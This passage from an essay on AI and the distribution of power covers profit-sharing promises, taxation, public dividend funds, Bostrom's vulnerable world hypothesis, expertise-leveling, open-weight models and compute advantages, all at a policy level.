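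The company might avoid paying even that. It could spend its revenue on new data centres and report little profit, or move its most profitable business to a subsidiary not bound by the promise. It might also be so powerful by then that no court could make it pay. OpenAI has already changed a similar promise. It once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares.

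Governments can tax companies without their consent, but companies can move profits to countries with lower taxes. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on large companies' profits, but in January 2025 the American government declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Taxes on workers would also bring in less if AI took their jobs, and individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines how job losses and a larger share of income going to owners of capital would affect the federal debt.

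Another possibility is a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that distributes the wealth from AI gains economic leverage over the voters who are supposed to hold it to account. If citizens owned the shares themselves, the government would have less leverage, though many people might sell theirs early to pay their bills.

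### A cheap means of mass destruction

A discovery could also give a small group the power to harm everyone else. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one mainly by luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, so only states have built them. Before physicists understood how such weapons would work, nobody could have been sure that people wouldn't be able to make them at home, which might have led to the destruction of many cities.

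Even very good policing might not be enough. If everyone on Earth could make such a weapon and one person in ten million wanted to use it, about 800 people would try. Police who stopped 99 percent of them would miss eight.

A faster search would uncover inventions sooner, including dangerous ones, leaving people less time to prepare for each. It could also find defences sooner, but a threat might spread faster than people can put the defences in place. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one by one. The danger would be greater if models skilled in biology arrived before adequate safeguards against misuse.

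A black ball would spread destructive power, which could justify concentrating other kinds of power. Bostrom argues that a world where individuals could cause such destruction might need extremely effective policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. If the danger came from states, it would need a global authority able to restrain them. He recognises that such powers could lead to tyranny, and he doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball.

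A government that wanted these powers anyway could use the threat as an excuse. It might say its AI had found something too dangerous to describe, and the public could not check. Several independent bodies could examine the evidence in secret, but citizens would still have to trust them.

The urn comparison also leaves out some choices people have. Researchers can decide which fields to search, and an invention that would otherwise be disastrous may do little harm once a defence exists. Governments could delay the most dangerous research and fund protective work first. Chan and colleagues, for example, recommend funding better medical countermeasures against biological threats that AI makes possible. These measures would need much less surveillance than Bostrom's extreme case, but they would work only if somebody recognised the danger early.

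### How power could spread

AI could give many people abilities that only rich or powerful people have now. A tenant could get legal advice as good as the landlord's, and a small country could negotiate a trade agreement with help equivalent to a thousand economists. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call one of their five kinds of technological change "expertise-leveling". Cheap expertise would help the tenant, although lawyers might earn less.

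Competition could also pass most of the gains on to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that consumers had received most of the rest. If several developers sold equally good systems, none could charge far more than its costs or gain much by threatening to withdraw its system. But his estimate would be a poor guide if one developer stayed far ahead or used its discoveries itself instead of selling them.

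RAND, an American research organisation, has published an argument that a superintelligence already exists, distributed across millions of models and agents that together can do things no single model can. Even if that claim is too strong, nobody could easily take back all the open-weight models that people have already copied. That limits how far a developer or a government could monopolise AI. It also makes dangerous uses harder to stop, because rules for a few leading companies don't reach everyone who has a copy.

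Access to the same model would not make people equally powerful, because some could afford to run many more copies. How much that matters depends on the task. Once a tenant's AI has understood a lease perfectly, the landlord gains nothing by having a thousand copies read it. But in war or financial trading, a side that thinks slightly better or faster than its opponent may win every time, so the side with more computing power keeps its advantage no matter how good cheap models become.

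Power is more likely to spread if several developers keep pace with one another, discoveries become public quickly, and useful systems run on ordinary computers. It is more likely to become concentrated if one group stays ahead long enough to use its discoveries, those discoveries stay secret, and further progress requires enormous data centres. Citizens would be in a much stronger position if laws limiting whose orders military AI could follow were in place before it replaced most soldiers, and if citizens owned shares in AI companies before their wages fell.

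Wide access makes it harder for one group to dominate the rest, but it also raises the risk of misuse, so no single rule would suit every system. Tools for finding software flaws are an especially hard case, because a criminal could do great damage with them and so could a government that alone had them. Courts, legislatures, independent security teams and several allied countries could share such tools without making them public, so that each could check on the others.
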